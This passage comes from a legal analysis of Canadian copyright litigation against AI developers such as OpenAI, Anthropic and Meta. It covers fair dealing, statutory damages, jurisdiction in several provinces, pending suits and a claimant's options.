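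So OpenAI has a reasonable chance at the first step. It can argue that training is research into language, and a user who asks about nursing homes is doing research in the ordinary sense. The publishers would answer that the lawyers and shoppers in those cases wanted to learn something from the works themselves, while OpenAI copied articles to make a product.

At the second step, *CCH* gives six factors.

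| Factor in *CCH* | How it might apply to OpenAI's training |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the dealing | A commercial product weighs against OpenAI, but does not rule out fairness |
| Character of the dealing | OpenAI may have kept many copies for years, though few people read them |
| Amount of the dealing | It copied whole articles, which can be fair if the purpose requires it |
| Alternatives to the dealing | It might have trained on text that copyright does not protect |
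| Nature of the work | The public benefits when news circulates, but the publishers already circulate it |
| Effect of the dealing on the work | Answers that replace articles would weigh heavily against it |

Canadian fair dealing is stricter than American fair use about which purposes qualify, but in one way more generous to users when courts assess fairness. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *CCH* that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to fairness, because otherwise copyright owners could narrow users' rights by offering licences. That weakens the Canadian publishers' likely argument that OpenAI should have paid them because it pays other news organizations. American courts sometimes count lost licence fees as market harm, although the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* refused to do so for AI training.

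An Ontario decision on scraping is more encouraging for the publishers. In *Trader v. CarGurus* (2017 ONSC 1841), an American company copied photographs of cars from Canadian dealers' websites for its own car-shopping site. It argued that this was fair dealing because shoppers were researching cars, but the judge rejected the defence. However, CarGurus had shown the public the complete photographs, and OpenAI would stress that training doesn't display anything to the public.

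OpenAI looks more likely to lose on retrieval than on training. The previews in *Bell* were short, low-quality, and likely to lead people to buy the song. But an answer that draws on a news article often removes the reader's reason to open it.

Canada has no specific copyright exception for text and data mining, the copying of works so that software can analyze them. Japan, Singapore and the European Union all have one in some form. A parliamentary committee recommended one for Canada in 2019, and the federal government consulted on the question in 2021 and again between October 2023 and January 2024. Its summary of the second consultation, published in February 2025, described the disagreement between technology companies and rights-holders without proposing an amendment. Parliament had not added an exception by late 2026. If it did, the exception would probably not excuse copying OpenAI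 had already done, because courts presume that statutes apply only to the future.

### Statutory damages on 10,000 works

Statutory damages let a copyright owner recover a sum for each work without proving a loss. Suppose a court found that a developer had infringed copyright in 10,000 articles from one publisher.

| | Canada (CAD) | United States (USD) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range per work | 500 to 20,000 | 750 to 30,000 |
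| Maximum per work if wilful | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Normal range for 10,000 works | 5 million to 200 million | 7.5 million to 300 million |
| Maximum for 10,000 works if wilful | 200 million | 1.5 billion |
| Registration | Not required | Required, usually before the infringement began |

The Canadian range in the table applies to commercial infringement. Both countries' laws provide one award per work, no matter how many times the developer copied it.

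The American amounts are higher, but a Canadian publisher might not be able to claim them. A copyright owner generally cannot get statutory damages for infringement that began before it registered the work with the US Copyright Office, unless it registered within three months of publication. If the publisher had never registered its 10,000 articles, it would have to prove its actual losses or the developer's profits in an American court, but it could still claim the full statutory amount in Ontario.

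Owners of American works must also register them before suing for infringement, a rule from which foreign works are exempt. The rule does not cover claims about removed copyright information, the only kind that the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet brought against OpenAI. Another New York judge dismissed their case in November 2024 because they had not shown any concrete harm.

Newspapers face a further difficulty in the United States because a compilation counts as one work. If the 10,000 articles had appeared in 100 daily issues and the court treated each issue as a compilation, the normal range would fall to between US$75,000 and US$3 million. The publisher would argue that it also published every article separately online.

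Canadian judges have more freedom than U.S. judges to reduce an award. They can award as little as $200 per work if the developer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing. They can award even less under the exception for works in a single medium.

In *CarGurus*, the company had infringed copyright in 152,532 photographs, so the $500 minimum would have produced an award of about $76 million. But the judge awarded $2 per photograph, or $305,064. At that rate, the publisher with 10,000 articles would receive $20,000, and the publishers suing OpenAI would receive $21.3 million for all 10.65 million works instead of $213 billion.

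They would argue that OpenAI deserves much harsher treatment, since judges also consider bad faith and the need to deter others. An award of $2 per article would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. But neither $213 billion nor even the $5.3 billion minimum is a realistic estimate of what a Canadian judge would award.

### What an American result would mean in Ontario

If Judge Stein rules that training is fair use, the Ontario court does not have to follow him. The Supreme Court of Canada warned in *Compo* that judges should read American copyright decisions carefully, because the two countries' laws rest on different concepts. Judge Stein's findings on how training works could still be persuasive. His view of whether ChatGPT replaces news articles could be too, since the effect on the work is also a factor in *CCH*.

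A ruling against OpenAI would not establish its liability in Canada either. A party can normally hold an opponent to an earlier court's finding only if the same parties, or people closely connected with them, litigated the same question. The Canadian publishers are neither parties to the American suits nor closely connected with the parties, and the suits concern different articles and a different statute. An Ontario judge might stop OpenAI from disputing a specific fact that it had fully contested and lost in New York, because arguing it again would be an abuse of process. A judge would be unlikely to use this discretionary power while OpenAI was appealing.

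A settlement binds only those who agree to it, so the Ontario case would continue if The Times settled. A settlement could still affect the case, because Canadian newspapers often carry stories from American publications and agencies. If The Times owns some of the 5.45 million works that the publishers hold under non-exclusive licences, a settlement could give OpenAI permission to use those works. OpenAI could then argue that it had a legal reason to keep any benefit from them. OpenAI has had an agreement with the Associated Press, the American news agency, since 2023.

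Class settlements are different because they can bind people who never took part. An Ontario court will enforce a foreign class settlement against people in the province if the foreign court had a sufficient connection to the claims, someone adequately represented their interests, and they received proper notice. The Court of Appeal for Ontario set out these conditions in *Currie v. McDonald's* (2005) and let a lawsuit over the restaurant chain's contests go ahead because the notice to Canadians had been inadequate. The five news suits are not class actions, so this rule is unlikely to affect the newspapers suing in Toronto.

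A U.S. settlement could also influence the amount of a Canadian one. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers US$1.5 billion to end *Bartz*, about US$3,000 per book. That deal concerned pirated copies of books registered in the United States, so it is a poor guide to the value of a news article that anyone could read online. OpenAI's licences with news publishers would be a better guide, if the publishers suing in Canada can obtain them through disclosure.

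In Ontario, the publishers could only suspect that OpenAI had used Common Crawl's archive, but in its September brief in the American court, OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained models on a filtered version of the archive and had built other datasets that included news articles. A party's own statements are generally admissible against it, so the publishers can put that acknowledgment before an Ontario judge. They would still have to show that the datasets contained their articles.

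## What the ruling changes for other Canadian rights-holders

The Court of Appeal's OpenAI ruling binds Ontario's trial judges, and normally later panels of the same court, but only on the legal points that Justice Miller had to decide to dismiss the appeal. Judges in other provinces and in the Federal Court may find it persuasive but are not bound by it.

Other Ontario trial judges would start from Justice Kimmel's reasoning, even on points that Justice Miller did not rule on. The Supreme Court of Canada said in *R. v. Sullivan* (2022) that trial judges should generally follow earlier rulings of their own court, unless, for example, the earlier judge overlooked a binding precedent. A developer would ask judges to depart from Justice Kimmel's view on online business because she did not mention *Chevron* or *H.M.B. Holdings*.

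The judge's findings cover only OpenAI, so an illustrator who sues Midjourney in Ontario still has to show what Midjourney does in the province. Another rights-holder suing OpenAI could plead much the same facts as the publishers did, and OpenAI would have less reason to spend another two years contesting them.

### Jurisdiction in British Columbia, Quebec and the Federal Court

British Columbia's jurisdiction rules are in a statute, the Court Jurisdiction and Proceedings Transfer Act. It lists links to the province that courts presume are enough to give them jurisdiction. Many resemble the *Van Breda* factors, such as a tort committed in the province or a business carried on there. The list also includes restitutionary obligations that arose mainly in British Columbia, which could help with an unjust enrichment claim. Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia have similar statutes.

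A claimant in British Columbia hardly needs the Ontario ruling on online business, because trial judges there must already follow their own Court of Appeal's decision in *Equustek*. The contract link is harder to use than in Ontario, where the parties need only have made the contract in the province. In British Columbia, the disputed obligations must be ones that were to be performed largely in the province, unless the contract expressly chooses British Columbia law. A developer in Iowa that promised not to copy a website would probably keep or break that promise in Iowa. The owner of a website in Victoria could avoid this problem for future visits by adding a clause to its terms that chooses British Columbia law.

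Quebec's jurisdiction rules are more generous to plaintiffs. Article 3148 of its Civil Code gives its courts jurisdiction over a claim for money if the defendant committed a fault in Quebec, the plaintiff suffered injury there, or a party had to perform a contractual obligation there. In *Barrette c. Facebook Canada LTD et al* (2026), a proposed class action in the Quebec Superior Court, the judge began by asking whether this article gave the court jurisdiction.

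In Quebec, the injury can be purely financial. In *Infineon v. Option consommateurs* (2013), the Supreme Court let a Quebec class action over the price of memory chips go ahead against foreign manufacturers. But the loss has to occur in Quebec, not just be recorded in the accounts of someone who lives there. A Montreal novelist could argue that she lost licence fees at home, though an equivalent loss in Ontario would not be enough for an Ontario court.

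The Federal Court looks for a link between the dispute and Canada as a whole, so a server in Calgary and subscribers in Halifax both count. Foreign defendants can still object. In the Gowers case, Queen Productions and two Sony companies asked the court to strike the claim for lack of jurisdiction simpliciter, another name for personal jurisdiction (Federal Court, 2026). Such objections sometimes succeed. In *Desjean v. Intermix* (2006), the court refused to hear a proposed class action against an American company whose free software Canadians had downloaded, partly because the company had no office, staff or servers in Canada. The decision long predates chatbot subscriptions, but it is an unfavourable precedent for suing a developer that only releases free model weights.

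### The other pending suits

| Case | Court | Filed | Claims | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalScope v. OpenAI | Ontario Superior Court | 26 May 2026 | Copyright, website terms, unjust enrichment | New claim |
| Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press v. Anthropic | Ontario | 6 October 2026 | Copyright, digital locks, website terms, unjust enrichment | New claim |
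| MacKinnon v. Meta | B.C. Supreme Court | 16 April 2025 | Copyright | Proposed class action, continuing |
| Robillard v. Meta | Quebec Superior Court | Before December 2026 | Copyright | Proposed class action, continuing |
| Gagné v. Stability AI, Midjourney, Google and Runway | Federal Court | 30 July 2025 | Copyright | Proposed class action, hearing listed for February 2026 |

VerticalScope probably gains the most from the ruling. The Toronto company, which runs more than 1,200 online communities, including the bargain-hunting forum RedFlagDeals, is suing OpenAI in the same court and with the same law firm as the news publishers. According to *VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content* (Mach, 2026), its websites' terms allow only personal, non-commercial use, so it can rely on all three connecting factors that Justice Kimmel accepted.

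VerticalScope's main difficulty is copyright ownership, because forum members write much of the content. People who post on a forum usually keep the copyright and give the site a non-exclusive licence, which would not let VerticalScope sue for infringement. It could still sue over articles its staff wrote, and perhaps over its selection and arrangement of posts. Its contract claim does not require it to own the copyright.

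VerticalScope also emphasized ChatGPT's answers more than the news publishers did. It alleges that OpenAI sends Canadians VerticalScope's content verbatim, near-verbatim, summarized or paraphrased. That part of the claim could survive a ruling that the Copyright Act does not cover foreign training, although a summary that repeats only facts would not infringe. Mach also quotes an allegation that Canadians have used OpenAI's services "primarily to enable acts of copyright infringement". This resembles a section of the Act, written with piracy sites in mind, that covers online services whose main purpose is to enable infringement, but few judges would describe ChatGPT that way.

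The suit against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is nearly identical to the OpenAI case, except that CBC/Radio-Canada has not joined it. The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026) reports that the publishers accuse the company of scraping their sites to develop its models and to answer users' prompts. The Ontario ruling helps their arguments about website terms and online business, but they need new evidence connecting each Anthropic company they sue to Ontario.

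Timing may be a bigger problem for the publishers than it was in their case against OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, over three years before they sued, and it can argue that they should have suspected by then that it was copying their articles. Ontario's limit for the contract and unjust enrichment claims is two years, which makes 6 October 2024 the critical date. The same publishers sued OpenAI less than eight weeks after that date, so Anthropic will want to know when they first looked into Claude. Later copying is less affected, because each new copy starts its own limitation period.

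James MacKinnon, who wrote *The 100-Mile Diet*, is suing Meta on behalf of Canadian residents whose work it allegedly used without permission. *Canadian author files class action against Meta for allegedly training AI* (Singh, 2025) reports that he wants punitive damages and compensation for lost licensing revenue and loss of control over the work. He has also sued Nvidia, Anthropic and Databricks in the same court. According to Publishers Weekly's *Canadian author sues four AI companies for copyright infringement*, he alleges that Nvidia used a dataset of 196,640 books. That number matches Books3, a well-known collection of pirated books.

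The Ontario ruling is useful to MacKinnon because Justice Kimmel distinguished a court's power from the reach of the Copyright Act. The B.C. Supreme Court is a superior court with inherent jurisdiction, so a judge there could also treat territorial scope as a question about the merits. The court would still have to decide that question, and Entangled Text reports that Meta had already raised it by October. MacKinnon also named Facebook Canada as a defendant. A court can easily take jurisdiction over a Canadian subsidiary, but he would have to show that the subsidiary took some part in the copying.

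In Quebec, the authors suing Meta in *Robillard* can rely on article 3148, so they have little need for Ontario's connecting factors. At the authorization stage, Quebec's version of certification, they need to show only an arguable case. But judges can decide a pure question of law at that stage if the class action depends on it, so Meta could ask the Quebec court to adopt the reasoning in *Clare*.

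The artists' case is in the most difficult position because it is in the Federal Court, which decided *Clare*. Other judges of that court are not bound by the ruling, but they would normally follow it unless they thought it was clearly wrong. The plaintiff, visual artist Mark Gagné, alleges that four companies copied millions of images using two datasets, LAION-400M and LAION-5B, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Mark Gagné v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*.

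Gagné may have a better argument than the authors had because of how those datasets work. LAION's datasets contain web addresses and captions, not images, so a developer has to download each image from the website that hosts it. If some of those websites were on Canadian servers, Gagné could point to an event in Canada, but that would not be enough under the fixation rule. His complaint that the image generators imitate artists' styles is weaker, because copyright does not protect a style.

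### What a new claimant has to decide

A claimant whose website has terms of use will usually want to sue in a provincial superior court because of the claim for breach of contract. The choice of court is less clear for a claimant with only a copyright claim.

| | Ontario | British Columbia | Quebec | Federal Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can hear a separate contract claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normally no |
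| Effect of *Clare* | Persuasive | Persuasive | Persuasive | Judges normally follow it |
| Legal fees if a class fails at certification | Loser usually pays part of the winner's | Usually each side pays its own | Usually each side pays its own | Usually each side pays its own |

After *Clare*, an author who can point only to foreign copying has little reason to start in the Federal Court, even though its orders apply across Canada and its judges hear many copyright cases. A superior court might give her more time, but if she would lose on territorial scope anyway, that would mostly increase her legal fees.

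The choice between suing alone and joining a class action depends mainly on how many works the claimant owns. Sana Halwani, who represents both VerticalScope and the news publishers, told Mach that individual suits tend to move much faster because class actions have more procedural steps. An individual suit can still be slow, as the OpenAI case shows. If a claimant with one novel chooses statutory damages, the Copyright Act caps her award at $20,000, which is too little to justify paying for years of litigation.

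Class actions have worked in Canadian copyright disputes before, but slowly. In 1996, the freelance writer Heather Robertson began a class action against The Globe and Mail's publisher over electronic databases, and it settled for $11 million in 2009. As of early 2026, courts had not certified any of the proposed class actions against AI developers, according to Lepore and Sanft's *Year in Review*, which lists Apple, Microsoft and Google among the defendants.

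Judges often let only one case proceed when proposed classes overlap, so a claimant should check whether an existing class action would include her before filing a new one. The law firm Siskinds describes a case begun in British Columbia on 2 July 2025 whose proposed class includes authors, their employers, and anyone to whom they assigned or licensed their rights.

Whichever court she chooses, the claimant should plead specific facts about Canada, and in a provincial court about the province. The most useful are these:

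- **Crawler visits.** Server logs show when a developer's crawler visited, what it took and where the server was. Hosting companies often delete logs within weeks, so she should save them early.
- **Sales to Canadians.** Tax registration is useful evidence, because foreign sellers of digital services generally have to register for federal sales tax once they sell more than $30,000 a year to Canadian consumers.
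- **Answers that repeat the work.** She should save the prompt, the full answer, the date and the user's location.
- **Copies of the model in Canada.** Cloud companies often announce which models their Canadian data centres offer.

Evidence of sales helps mainly with jurisdiction, so she also needs facts that place some of the infringement in Canada.

The Copyright Act gives claimants three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the infringement. A court applies this limit only if the defendant pleads it, and any developer represented by a lawyer will do so.

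News reports could start the limitation period. In September 2023, The Atlantic published a searchable database of the books in Books3, and in March 2025 it did the same for LibGen, a much larger pirate library. A developer might argue that any author listed in the first database had only until September 2026 to sue. The author could answer that the database showed only that her book was in the collection, not that this developer had used it. Class action laws in Ontario and British Columbia generally pause the limitation period for class members once somebody files a case that covers them. The Federal Court's rules have no clear equivalent, so an author who was counting on *Clare* has reason to get legal advice quickly.

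### A large publisher and a novelist

Suppose an American developer sells chatbot subscriptions across Ontario. It has scraped the website of a Toronto magazine company, which has 400,000 articles, a paywall and terms forbidding commercial copying. It has also downloaded a Kingston writer's only novel from a pirate library. All the copies it made are on computers in California.

The magazine company can base jurisdiction on the developer's business in Ontario, on its website terms, and perhaps on infringement in the province, so losing on one of these would not end the case. The novelist can rely only on the developer's business in Ontario. The developer never visited her website, so it made no contract with her, and nothing it did with her book took place in Ontario. Her case depends heavily on whether Justice Miller agreed that online sales can count as business in the province.

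The publisher would also have more claims left than the novelist if a judge follows *Clare*. It could still sue over the breach of its terms, any paywall the crawler bypassed, and answers that repeat its articles to people in Canada. The novelist would need proof that the chatbot reproduces her book, and a chatbot is less likely to reproduce an obscure novel than a bestseller widely quoted online.

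Her best argument may be about how the developer downloaded the book. Pirate libraries often distribute their collections through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file usually upload pieces of it to others at the same time. Authors suing Meta in California have accused it of distributing their books this way. If the developer's computers sent pieces of the novel to people in Canada, the novelist could rely on *SOCAN*, which covers transmissions received in Canada. She would need network records to prove this, and a few fragments of a file might not amount to a substantial part of the book.

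On the merits, the novelist may have the more sympathetic case. Anyone could open the magazine's free articles in a browser, whereas the developer took her novel from a library that had no right to distribute it. A Canadian judge might well count the pirated source against the developer when deciding whether its dealing was fair, much as the judge in *Bartz* did with Anthropic's library of pirated books.

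She may therefore do better in the United States, where territorial scope would not be a problem. If she has an American publisher, it may have registered the book with the US Copyright Office in time for her to claim statutory damages. Few Canadian magazines register their articles there. In Canada, her realistic option is a class action.

The magazine company can also strengthen its claims over future copying by blocking crawlers on its server, requiring readers to click to accept its terms, and sending those terms to the developer. The novelist can do little about copies that the developer made years ago.

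### How much the ruling matters

Lepore and Sanft, whose firm acts for the publishers, call Justice Kimmel's decision a "watershed moment" and conclude that Canadian courts are "open for business". They highlight her view that similar lawsuits under different laws in another country are no reason to block a Canadian one. They also expect American defences to be less useful in Canada, because fair dealing does not treat transformative use as a factor.

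That last point may be too optimistic. Geist describes an Indian ruling in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. The court drew on *CCH*, the Canadian precedent on fair dealing, and asked whether the use was confined to training, whether it competed with ANI or harmed its legitimate commercial interests, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. It answered all three in OpenAI's favour. The case still has to go to a full trial, and ANI had offered no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue. Canadian publishers would need stronger evidence of harm, but the ruling shows that a court can use Canadian principles to excuse AI training.

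Other commentators treat the OpenAI decision mainly as a preliminary win. Sookman called it important but stressed that it left territorial scope open. Stephens had no doubt that OpenAI does business in Canada and welcomed the decision as a victory for Canadian sovereignty, but warned that a court might still find no infringement.

*Clare* has made the sceptics' reading more convincing for authors and artists whose work reached a developer through a dataset abroad. The optimistic reading fits website owners better, since they have contract claims and often face continued scraping. The practical gain for them is access to evidence, because a developer that cannot get an Ontario case dismissed at the start may have to disclose what it copied and where. The developer may prefer to pay for a licence.

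Even after the ruling, the publishers had no licence agreement with Anthropic by October 2026. They say in their claim that the company built its business without a valid licence from any of them, The Canadian Press reports. Their case against OpenAI had not settled either, almost a year after Justice Kimmel's decision. They were also pressing the federal government to take a position on AI and copyright, which its national AI strategy had not addressed. If OpenAI signs a deal with them, it will be hard to tell how much the Ontario ruling contributed, because Judge Stein's fair use decision in New York could change both sides' bargaining positions at any time.
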